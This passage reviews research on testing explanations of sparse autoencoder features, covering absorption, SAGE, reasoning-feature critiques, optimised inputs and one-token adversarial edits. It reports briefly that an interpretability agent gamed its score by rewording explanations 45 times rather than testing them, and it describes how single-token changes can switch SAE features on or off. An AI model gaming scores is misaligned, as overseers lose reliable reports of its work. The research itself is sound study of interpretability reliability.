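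This works only because "short" always begins with S. If the model sometimes used v without u, an SAE with absorption could not reconstruct that state, because it would have to subtract u and activations can't be negative. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four artificial properties. The SAE learned one clean feature for each property when the properties occurred independently. When one property occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general property into the specific feature, and the other two properties were unaffected.

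They also checked that the language model still had information about the first letter of "short". They prompted it for the letter and set SAE features to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right answer far more than zeroing any other. This effect was no longer significant if they first removed the part of the feature that points in the "begins with S" direction. The information was therefore still present, but the SAE had moved it to a different feature.

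The feature fails to activate on "short" because of the SAE, so the failure is little evidence about how the model handles first letters. The explanation "words that begin with S" is still wrong for this feature, and a researcher who used the feature to find such words would always miss "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or the number of active features did not remove it. In SAEs with few active features, letter features tended to miss many fitting words but rarely fired on others. With more active features, they tended to miss fewer fitting words but fire on more of the others. Tian and colleagues likewise found that sensitivity is higher when more features can be active. Absorption may also explain part of the decline in sensitivity with width, because a wider SAE has more room for specific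 features such as "short".

Sensitivity tests with ten texts will often fail to detect absorption. If a feature fails to activate on one fitting word in 100, the chance that none of ten texts contains such a word is 0.99^10, or about 90%. A tester could improve the odds by looking up the SAE's narrower features and asking for sentences about those.

### Features that lose their place

A feature can also become inactive because unrelated features outscore it. In a TopK SAE, only the k features with the highest scores can be active on an input. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that are active on a text stay active on a paraphrase of it. In one case, k was 128 and a feature ranked 128th on the original sentence. The paraphrase kept the sentence's content, but the feature dropped to 155th and became inactive. Features just above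 the cut-off became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

The researchers varied k and the width separately in SAEs trained on GPT-2, and measured the sensitivity of rare features (those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs).

| What varied | Smallest value | Middle value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

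A larger k made rare features less reliable, and width made almost no difference. This is roughly the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found. The type of SAE probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since they saw their trends in TopK SAEs as well.

The widest SAE in this experiment from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* had 12,288 features, far fewer than the 65,000 to one million in the main comparison by Tian and colleagues. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* also averages the model's internal state over all the tokens of a text before applying the SAE, whereas Tian and colleagues looked at individual tokens. Averaging mixes many weak signals together, which could increase competition around the cut-off. In a further test on the larger Gemma 2 9B, with k fixed at 64, widening the SAE from 16,384 to 65,536 features did lower the sensitivity of rare features, from 0.672 to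 0.647. The effect of width is therefore better supported for large SAEs than for small ones, and the effect of the number of active features remains unsettled.

Some of the losses may also be correct behaviour, because a feature for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word.

### Rival explanations in SAGE

The studies above test a finished explanation or feature. In Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, a language model uses the test results to improve the explanation, much as GPT-4 did for OpenAI but over several rounds. GPT-5 reads the ten top-activating examples of an SAE feature and proposes four rival explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature strongly if the explanation is right. The system measures the activation, and GPT-5 chooses one of four outcomes.

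| Outcome | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | the text activates the feature as strongly as predicted | the explanation becomes part of the final description |
| Refine | the activation partly matches the prediction | GPT-5 changes the explanation and writes a new test |
| Refute | the activation contradicts the prediction | GPT-5 keeps the explanation and writes a different test to find out why |
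| Reject | repeated tests fail | GPT-5 drops the explanation |

Despite its name, the "refute" outcome keeps the explanation for a second test, which makes sense because the first text may have failed for an incidental reason, such as an unusual context. The rounds continue until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation, or until the system reaches a limit. If GPT-5 accepts several explanations that don't overlap, the final description presents the feature as polysemantic.

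Testing helped with the "n't" feature mentioned earlier, which fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". SAGE's final explanation limits the feature to the end of "can't" and notes that it occasionally activates on other tokens. For another feature, described as responding to "multithreading synchronization" in software, SAGE confirmed that it fires on locking commands in several programming languages. SAGE then tried "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate the feature. This sentence is a good test because it shares a word with the activating examples but not their subject.

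Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia's on two measures. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the explanation, and a sentence counts as a success if the feature's activation on it is more than half the highest activation in the top ten examples. Predictive accuracy, like OpenAI's score, is a correlation between predicted and true activations on real texts. The figures below are averages over the four layers they tested in each model.

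| Model | Generative: Neuronpedia | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: Neuronpedia | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled in two of the models, while predictive accuracy rose only a little. The sample had only ten features per layer, 120 in total, so a few unusual features could considerably change the result for a single layer. An activation at 40% of the maximum counts as a failure, so features with low generative scores may still have activated on some of the sentences counted as failures.

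### Tests that mostly seek confirmation

SAGE's test texts are mainly examples that should activate the feature. They can show that an explanation is too broad, as the sentences with "won't" and "don't" did, but not that it is too narrow. Suppose a feature fires on all negative contractions, and the proposed explanation is "the word 'can't'". Every test sentence written from this explanation contains "can't" and activates the feature. The system therefore accepts the explanation with a generative accuracy of 1, even though the feature also fires on "won't" and "don't".

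The system has some protection against this, because one of the rival explanations may be the broader one, and its tests would then succeed too. GPT-5 is also instructed to include at least one hypothesis about text that should not activate the feature, and it can request further tests, including negative ones, before the final description. The instructions give "She left for Paris." and "I bought it for $5." as examples. But a negative sentence is useful only if there is some reason to suspect the feature might fire on it, and the instructions limit the extra tests to two or three per hypothesis.

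This weakness may also explain the difference between SAGE's two results. Generative accuracy counts only missed activations, which are what most of SAGE's tests look for. Predictive accuracy uses real texts with high, medium and low activations, so an explanation that is too narrow can lower it. SAGE's advantage was much smaller on this measure. To look for unexpected activations, a language model would have to write texts that don't fit the explanation but might still activate the feature. Another group later used this approach to test features said to detect reasoning.

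### Agents with instructions to break the explanation

Some newer systems test explanations on adversarial texts. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes positive, negative, borderline and adversarial texts for each SAE feature, 24 in total by default, and sets a target accuracy of 0.80. An explanation can reach that target with 20 correct predictions. If the texts were divided equally between the four kinds, an explanation could be wrong about four of the six adversarial texts and still pass, provided its other predictions were correct. The system also reports accuracy for each kind of text, and the accuracy on adversarial texts is more informative about counterexamples than the overall accuracy.

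An agent given good tests might not use them. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for writing four kinds of test: sentences that should activate an SAE feature, sentences that should not, pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger, and sentences meant to break the explanation. The agent could also examine weaker activations and change a feature's activation to see the effect on the output. In one case, it wrote sentences about music videos and found that a feature responded to recorded evidence rather than to the word "video" in general.

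Overall, though, the agent did no better than Delphi, a program that writes an explanation from activating examples in a single step. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 features by the agent, Delphi, and human experts who could also test their own sentences.

| Who wrote the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Average including a third, embedding-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
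| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

The agent often tried to raise its score instead of testing its explanation. For one feature it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then reworded the explanation 45 times in a row without investigating further, for a gain of 2%. In several runs it found a correct explanation partway through and replaced it with a worse one.

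Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the low human scores weak evidence that the features limit how well any short explanation can do, for instance because of absorption or polysemanticity. Their examples also point to a problem with the scoring. One person described a feature as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Because the human explanation also covers "so far", much of the difference probably comes from how the scoring model applied it.

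These results are consistent with SAGE's, which also improved little when the test was to predict activations on existing text. Detection and fuzzing don't use the sentences that the agent wrote to find counterexamples to its explanations, so the results don't show that those explanations had as many counterexamples as Delphi's. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both the agent and Delphi, so a high score on these tests doesn't show that anyone has looked for counterexamples.

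## Counterexamples to features said to detect reasoning

Language models often solve hard problems more reliably when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Several groups have reported finding SAE features behind this ability. Ma and colleagues searched for counterexamples to such features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (also circulated as *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*). None of the features that reached the final test passed it.

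### How researchers chose reasoning features

The usual method compares a feature's activation on reasoning traces with its activation on other text and keeps the features with the largest difference. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used a version based on words. They studied a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to write long reasoning traces. By comparing DeepSeek's traces with ordinary solutions to the same problems, they chose ten "reasoning words" that were much more common in the traces. Their examples of such words include "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They then scored each feature:

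score = R × H^0.7 − O.

R is the feature's share of all feature activation near a reasoning word (from two tokens before it to three after), and O is its share everywhere else. H runs from 0 to 1 and is highest for a feature that responds equally to all ten words. The researchers read the activating texts of the 200 top-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration of alternatives or reflection on earlier steps. When they amplified single features, the model often did better on hard questions. They concluded that specific, interpretable parts of the model are causally linked to its reasoning.

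Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, gave two small models school mathematics problems, either alone or after three examples with step-by-step solutions. They ranked SAE features by how much their activations differed between the two prompts, then copied the activations of the top-ranked features from the step-by-step run into the plain run. In the larger model, this made the correct answer more probable. But copying randomly chosen features often worked better. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. This also suggests that a large difference in activation is a poor guide to which features matter.

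Other groups used different signs of reasoning to choose features. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) splits a chain of thought into a verbal and a symbolic process and takes its reasoning features from the verbal one. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more probable and reports that steering with them raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

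Ma and colleagues object that reasoning traces differ from other text in wording and style as well as in reasoning. A feature that fires on the word "wait" would separate the two kinds of text quite well without detecting any reasoning.

### Three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature

To count as genuine under their definition, a feature must meet three criteria:

- It fires reliably on reasoning in many subjects and much less on other text.
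- It stays silent on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning traces, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Its activation hardly changes when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without altering the logic.

The definition of reasoning is broad and includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberate planning. Comparing activations on two collections tests only the first criterion, so a feature that passes is still just a candidate.

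### Why an SAE may keep the cue and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They write the model's internal state during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

The direction v₁ belongs to a cue such as "wait" and is always the same. The vector g stands for the reasoning itself, which varies from text to text and is spread evenly over n other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The SAE picks the activations z_i that minimise

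|h − Σ z_i v_i|² + λ Σ |z_i|,

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. If the directions are perpendicular, the solution is simple. Let x_i be the amount of h along direction i. The SAE moves every x_i towards zero by λ/2, and any x_i smaller than that becomes exactly zero.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, so every amount shrinks by 0.25. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared length. How much of the reasoning remains depends on how many directions it is spread over.

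| Directions (n) | Typical amount along each | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

With 100 directions, nearly every amount is below 0.25 and disappears, even though the reasoning is as large in total as the cue. The paper proves a similar result for TopK SAEs. Unlike absorption, this effect doesn't require one feature to be a special case of another.

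The argument depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If one direction were active whenever a model weighed alternatives, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The calculation therefore shows how an SAE could lose reasoning, but not whether reasoning in real models lacks a stable direction. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylized.

### Inserting trigger words into ordinary text

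For the experiments, they used two collections of reasoning traces, one from difficult mathematics problems and one from general questions, with passages from the Pile as ordinary text. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked features by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

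d = (average on traces − average on ordinary text) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. A feature that averages 6 on traces and 4 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, has a d of 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The main experiments covered seven combinations of model and layer, each with both collections of traces, for a total of 14 configurations. The top 100 features in each configuration became the candidates. As in the BERT study, the candidates depended heavily on the choice of collection. In the two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates for a given layer were the same for both collections. Many candidates were therefore already doubtful as detectors of reasoning in general.

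The researchers then found the words and short phrases that activated each candidate most strongly on average and inserted a few of them into ordinary text, typically three tokens in a text of 64. They tried eight methods, such as putting the words at the start, scattering them or replacing existing words. They calculated d again, this time between texts with and without the insertion, and classified each feature by the largest of its eight values.

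In each configuration, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded, with a d of at least 0.2. The shares below combine all 14 configurations.

| Shift after inserting words | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 or not significant | 26% |

A d of 0.2 is a weak response. If activations follow a bell curve, a random text with the inserted words has a higher activation than a random text without them about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. At a d of 0.8, the figure is 71%. Counting only medium and large shifts would lower the overall share of responsive candidates from 74% to 56%.

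The cut-off matters more for the older Gemma 2 models, which the paper covers in an appendix. In Gemma 2 2B, 43 of the 100 candidates from general questions responded, but only eight of them had a medium or large shift.

Using the largest of eight values makes a response more likely, but with 500 texts in each group, chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2. A greater weakness is that the comparison texts had nothing inserted, so the test can't separate the effect of a feature's own trigger words from that of any three stray words. Inserting any three words might have caused some of the small shifts.

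The inserted words also don't always activate a feature as strongly as reasoning does. The paper gives absolute activations for the configuration with the fewest responsive features. Inserting the words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning traces. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on the traces.

Large shifts are good evidence of unexpected activations, because a few words were enough to activate the feature in text without reasoning. They don't show whether the feature would fail to activate on reasoning that lacks those words. A feature that responded partly to "therefore" and partly to a real deduction would also count as responsive, and the paraphrase test did not include the responsive candidates.

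### Counterexamples written by Gemini

Ma and colleagues next tested 248 candidate features that had not responded to inserted words, taking up to 20 from each configuration. The language model Gemini 3 Pro read a feature's top words and some activating traces, then proposed a pattern the feature might detect. As in SAGE, it wrote texts to test its proposal, but the aim here was to separate the feature's activation from reasoning. In each round it wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of activating traces that kept the reasoning.

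Let M be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counted as an unexpected activation if it activated the feature above 0.5 × M. A paraphrase counted as a missed activation if the feature stayed below 0.05 × M. Activations between these thresholds counted as neither, so a slightly weaker response to a paraphrase could not count against a feature. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

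None of the 248 features was judged genuine, and for 236 of them Gemini was highly confident that the feature detected something else. The result was the same for another 126 features from additional models and other ways of ranking candidates.

Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B shows what the counterexamples look like.

| Kind of text | Excerpt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | "I need to subtract the number of stamps she lost, which is 1" | fires |
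| Text about a chore | "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." | unexpected activation |
| Paraphrased trace | "She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step." | missed activation |

According to Gemini's analysis, this feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", and its activation was about 677 whether the phrase introduced a calculation or a chore. Many of the other features activated on similar phrases announcing a plan, or on formal phrases such as "We are given".

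### Could a sound feature have passed?

A feature could pass if Gemini failed to find convincing counterexamples. But Ma and colleagues do not report testing the procedure on a feature already known to match its description, so its rate of false rejections is unknown. They could have tested it on a feature with a well-supported explanation, such as the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. If the procedure had also rejected that feature, its results for the reasoning features would be much weaker evidence.

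Ten rounds allow 50 attempts of each kind, enough that even a fairly reliable feature might produce three failures. But for 75% of the 153 features whose round counts the paper reports, the search ended within two rounds. For those features, at least three of Gemini's first ten attempts of each kind succeeded, which suggests that the features fail often.

Some of the counterexamples are less convincing than those for feature 4010. One supposedly non-reasoning text for feature 14872 begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." The speaker then plans to look up the recommended pressure and work out which tyre is low. This looks like deliberate planning, which the paper's definition counts as reasoning, so the text may not be a false positive.

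Paraphrasing can also remove the reasoning. One trace that activates feature 491 contains a plan for answering a question about AI. A text listed among its paraphrases only states that "surrounding information allows AI systems to interpret user intent correctly". A feature that does detect reasoning could reasonably fail to activate on that text. Gemini both wrote the texts and judged the features, and the paper describes no check by human readers like the one Tian and colleagues did. Such a check would show how many of the 248 rejections depend on doubtful texts.

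The criteria are also stricter than some of the claims they are used to test. Galichin and colleagues sorted their features into uncertainty, exploration and reflection, and a reflection feature need not fire on a simple division problem. Such a feature would fail as a detector of reasoning in general but might still detect reflection across many wordings. To test that narrower claim, a researcher would have to paraphrase reflective passages and write other texts that sound reflective but are not.

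The traces were cut to 64 tokens, so the candidates probably reflect how solutions begin, which would explain why so many respond to phrases like "First, I need to". A model usually notices a mistake or changes its approach later in a solution, so features that detect this kind of reasoning may rarely have been tested.

### What steering did to the answers

Ma and colleagues also amplified the three features at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B that best separated mathematics traces from ordinary text. They added each feature's direction to the model's internal state at twice the feature's highest activation on the traces, then measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

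| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

In the abstract, Ma and colleagues describe "minimal changes", and in their summary for general readers they write that changing such features has "little effect" on benchmark performance. These descriptions fit only feature 578. Amplifying feature 1053 reduced the number of correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond from 75 to 27. The phrase in the main text, "minimal changes or degradations", is more accurate.

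The large drops show that these features can strongly affect the output, but they are still weak evidence that the features have anything to do with reasoning. GPQA questions offer four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. The steered model scored 13.6%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Pushing the internal state equally far in a random direction might do similar damage, but the paper reports no such comparison.

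### The case for the original features

Galichin and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, two months after the first version of the critique, but it doesn't respond to the critique. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but didn't test the 46 features directly, choosing their own candidates by Cohen's d instead. In that SAE, 77% of the candidates from mathematics traces and 59% of those from general questions responded to inserted words. A similar share of the 46 features might respond too, especially since Galichin and colleagues found them through reasoning words, but nobody has shown this.

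The best argument for the 46 features comes from an experiment on when they appear. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued its training with reasoning traces, with the DeepSeek version of the model, or with both. They counted one of the 46 as present in an SAE if that SAE had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

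| SAE training | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Original model, reasoning traces | 4% |
| DeepSeek model, ordinary text | 0% |
| DeepSeek model, reasoning traces | 60% or 51%, depending on the order of training |

Only 4% of the features appeared once the SAE was trained on reasoning traces. If the features only detected words, one might expect the rest to appear then too, because the traces contain those words. However, DeepSeek's training could have changed the direction in which the model represents a word, and the comparison would then count the old and new detectors of that word as different features. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can miss a rotated feature.

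Their steering results are less persuasive. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, is only four more correct answers, since the competition has 30 problems. They had also selected most of the features for this test because those features improved results on another set of mathematics problems.

Ma and colleagues point out that a feature can improve accuracy without being a reasoning feature. In earlier work by other researchers, a model did much better on competition problems when "wait" replaced the marker that ends its thinking. A feature that only promotes this word could therefore help by making the model continue. This may explain some of the gains, since amplifying several of the features led to longer traces. It doesn't explain the largest gain on AIME, where the traces were slightly shorter than usual, although that gain was four problems and could also be due to chance.

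### Is reasoning spread over many features?

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. A feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or the model might spread the relevant information over many features or represent it in a way an SAE can't capture. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test. The strong results Chen and colleagues got with random features are also consistent with the information being widely spread.

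The type of SAE may be part of the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, build on the critique and train SAEs on the model's internal state averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging should weaken a cue on one token more than a property that lasts the whole passage.

They illustrate the aim with backtracking, or giving up one approach and trying another. A good feature would fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" but not on "Please wait by the entrance". After they removed the cue words from reasoning texts, one of their SAEs still detected 66% of backtracking cases, compared with under 5% for two SAEs trained on single tokens.

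This makes it less likely that the failures in the earlier study were due only to an impossible standard, at least for reasoning without cue words. It also suggests that the model represents backtracking in a form an SAE can recover. But the new SAE still missed a third of the cases, and Wang and colleagues did not have a language model search for counterexamples to its features. They also used a different model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, so their results don't show whether the same training would have produced better candidates in the Gemma and Llama models.

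## Inputs found by numerical optimisation

Most of the tests so far used text that people had already written or that a language model had generated. Numerical optimisation can instead start from any text, even a random string of tokens, and change it step by step to make one component's activation as high or as low as possible. Because the activation guides the search, it can find strings that are in no existing collection and that neither a person nor a language model would write.

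Researchers first did this with image models. An image is a grid of numbers that can each change by a tiny amount. The gradient shows how much the activation would rise if a given number rose slightly. A program uses the gradient to adjust all the numbers so that the activation rises, then repeats the process. *Feature Visualization* (2017) popularised the method as a way to see what part of a network responds to. For example, the top-activating pictures for one unit suggested that it responded to baseballs, while the optimised image suggested stripes. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates the cause of a unit's response from things that merely accompany the cause, which is also the purpose of a contrast set.

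### Why text is harder than images

A token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". A program can smoothly adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses for it, but the result usually matches no real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that replacing the adjusted embedding with that of the nearest token can lose most of the activation. Trying every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^12, or about 2 × 10^56, texts of 12 tokens.

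The usual solution is to use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Suppose one position in the text holds token x, with embedding e_x, and let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to that embedding. The estimated effect of replacing x with token y is

(e_y − e_x) · g.

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The program shortlists the tokens with the best estimates at each position, often a few hundred, and picks some replacements from the shortlists at random. It then runs the model on each changed text and keeps the text with the highest activation. In an invented example, a text has an activation of 3.0 and the program tries three replacements.

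| Replacement | Estimated change | Activation when tried |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4.0 | 2.1 |
| B | +2.5 | 5.2 |
| C | +2.0 | 3.4 |

The program keeps B and starts the next step from there. The estimate for A was badly wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a whole token is a large change.

In practice the estimates are poor. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, checked them on 50 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, higher-ranked tokens were hardly more likely than lower-ranked ones to raise the activation, although they produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. The search also gets stuck when no single swap helps, for instance because an important word consists of two tokens. Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on one neuron from different random starts, and the highest activation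 per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so one failed run is weak evidence that a component has no unexpected trigger.

### A penalty for unnatural text

A search that cares only about activation usually produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural text, in a method they call Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). It looks for the text t that maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × C(t), where C(t) = (1/n) × Σ −ln(p_i).

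Here f(t) is the component's activation, n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that a language model assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. C(t) is the text's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. A larger λ favours more natural text over higher activation.

Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.5% per token. The standard deviation is 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat passages below about 6 as reasonably normal text.

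The best value of λ differs between components, so EPO uses several at once. It keeps one text for each of eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 10. In each round, it makes 32 changed versions of every text and selects the best of all 256 for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one text and continues from that one, which helps it escape local optima.

The result is a Pareto frontier, a set of texts in which a higher activation always comes with a higher cross-entropy. These four texts come from the frontier for a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B.

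| Text | Cross-entropy | Activation | Best of the four when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" | 3.7 | −0.05 | 10 |
| "HRC) and other discoursing organizations. In Chap" | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1 |
| "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 12.0 | 6.7 | 0.1 |

A tester can read along the curve to see how far from ordinary text the component's behaviour starts to contradict its explanation.

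Much of optimisation's advantage comes from strings that don't resemble ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, using random directions in the model's internal state as targets. EPO reached much higher values when they allowed any string, but the scan did slightly better when they accepted only EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6. A scan can also cover thousands of components at once, whereas each EPO run takes about 200 seconds and covers one.

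### What the search found for an "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Using EPO, they found that it also fires on misspellings such as "exmaple", and on odd combinations such as "example f.ie." and "ie example, if". Its activation on the best optimised text was 10.2, higher than on any passage in 500 million tokens of the Pile.

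The misspellings are unexpected if the label is "the phrase 'for example'", but they fit the broader label "phrases that introduce an example". The combinations fit the broader label too. To Thompson and colleagues, they also suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately, so that a text with two of them activates it more than a text with one. Ordinary examples would rarely reveal this, because people seldom write "i.e." and "for example" together.

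This explanation covers only activations above 5. Many unrelated texts produce weaker activations, and searching for the maximum misses these texts, as does looking only at top-activating examples.

The easiest way to activate a component is often to include what its label describes, so a search for high activation alone may not find counterexamples. Thompson and colleagues had this problem when they looked for texts that make the model predict the word "dog" next. The search often just repeated "dog", so they rejected any text that contained it. A tester could similarly ban the words in a label and see what else activates the component. To look for missed activations, the tester would minimise the activation while only allowing text that fits the label.

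### Optimised text for SAE features

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built a set of tasks for comparing such methods. One part asks each method to write fluent text that activates a given SAE feature as strongly as possible. They chose 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B by three properties:

- density, the share of tokens on which the feature fires
- vocabulary diversity, from features that fire on a single word to those that fire on many related ones
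- locality, from features that fire on one token to those that stay active over a whole paragraph

Each property had three levels, and the researchers included at least two features for each of the 27 combinations. They left out features that fire on more than 2% or fewer than 0.001% of tokens. The detailed results cover 102 features, all from Gemma.

One study compared plain gradient search (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG), Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) and two new versions of EPO. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the current texts every 50 rounds and proposes more natural ones. In EPO-Inpainting, the program keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, and a second model rewrites most of the others. GPT-4o also wrote texts without gradient information, using the feature's Neuronpedia description and its top-activating examples.

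Only texts with a cross-entropy from 3 to 9 counted. Texts below this range often repeat one word, and texts above it are often clearly not fluent.

| Method | Features with at least one text in the range | Share of features on which it beat the top-activating examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 101 | 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 97% |
| GCG | 80 | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 75 | 17% |

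EPO-Inpainting did best, beating standard EPO on 60% of features and losing on 37%. The two new versions gained most on features with a diverse vocabulary.

The ranking of EPO and GCG depends on the fluency filter. EPO beat GCG on 92% of features in *ContextBench*, but Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63% when they compared activations without limiting cross-entropy. They also gave GCG six separate texts to work on, whereas Graham and colleagues gave it one.

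The filter defines fluency loosely. Graham and colleagues checked cross-entropy against the judgment of five people, who rated 80 sentences from 0 to 5. Sentences with lower cross-entropy tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the sentences came from a different task, in which the methods edited one sentence of a story, and a good ordering doesn't show that a text with a cross-entropy of 9 reads naturally. That value corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 8,000 per token and is far above the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used. The lower limit may also remove normal writing, since more than half of GPT-4o's texts fell outside the range, probably because they were too predictable.

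High activations alone don't contradict a label, and Graham and colleagues did not count how many of the optimised texts fell outside the features' descriptions. They do show two cases where the published information was misleading. The top-activating examples of one feature were mostly about recent celebrities, but texts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature fired mostly on the number "1", which its Neuronpedia description did not convey. The texts GPT-4o wrote from that description activated the feature only weakly, while EPO, which did not use the description, found the number.

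### Changing one token to switch a feature on or off

Optimisation can also start from a normal sentence and look for the smallest edit that changes a feature's activity. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) allowed a change to only one token. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on four kinds of short text, including news headlines and film reviews. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the features at the end, where the model's activations should represent the meaning of the sentence.

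In some tests, the input was optimised so that its features would resemble those of an unrelated text, while other tests had no particular target. The first version of the study, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), gives these success rates for single features on sentences about art and the humanities, with sentences about science and technology as the unrelated texts.

| Aim | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
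|---|---|---|
| Switch on a feature that is active on the unrelated text | 59% | 61% |
| Switch off a feature that is silent on the unrelated text | 86% | 85% |
| Switch off one of the original text's strongest features | 34% | 33% |
| Switch on one of the original text's weakest features | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the zeros mainly to "dead" features, which no text activates. The rates are averages over every position in the sentence, so a search that could choose the position would succeed more often. The revised study reports similar results. Over 60% of the chosen features could be manipulated, rising to about 90% when the aim was to switch them off.

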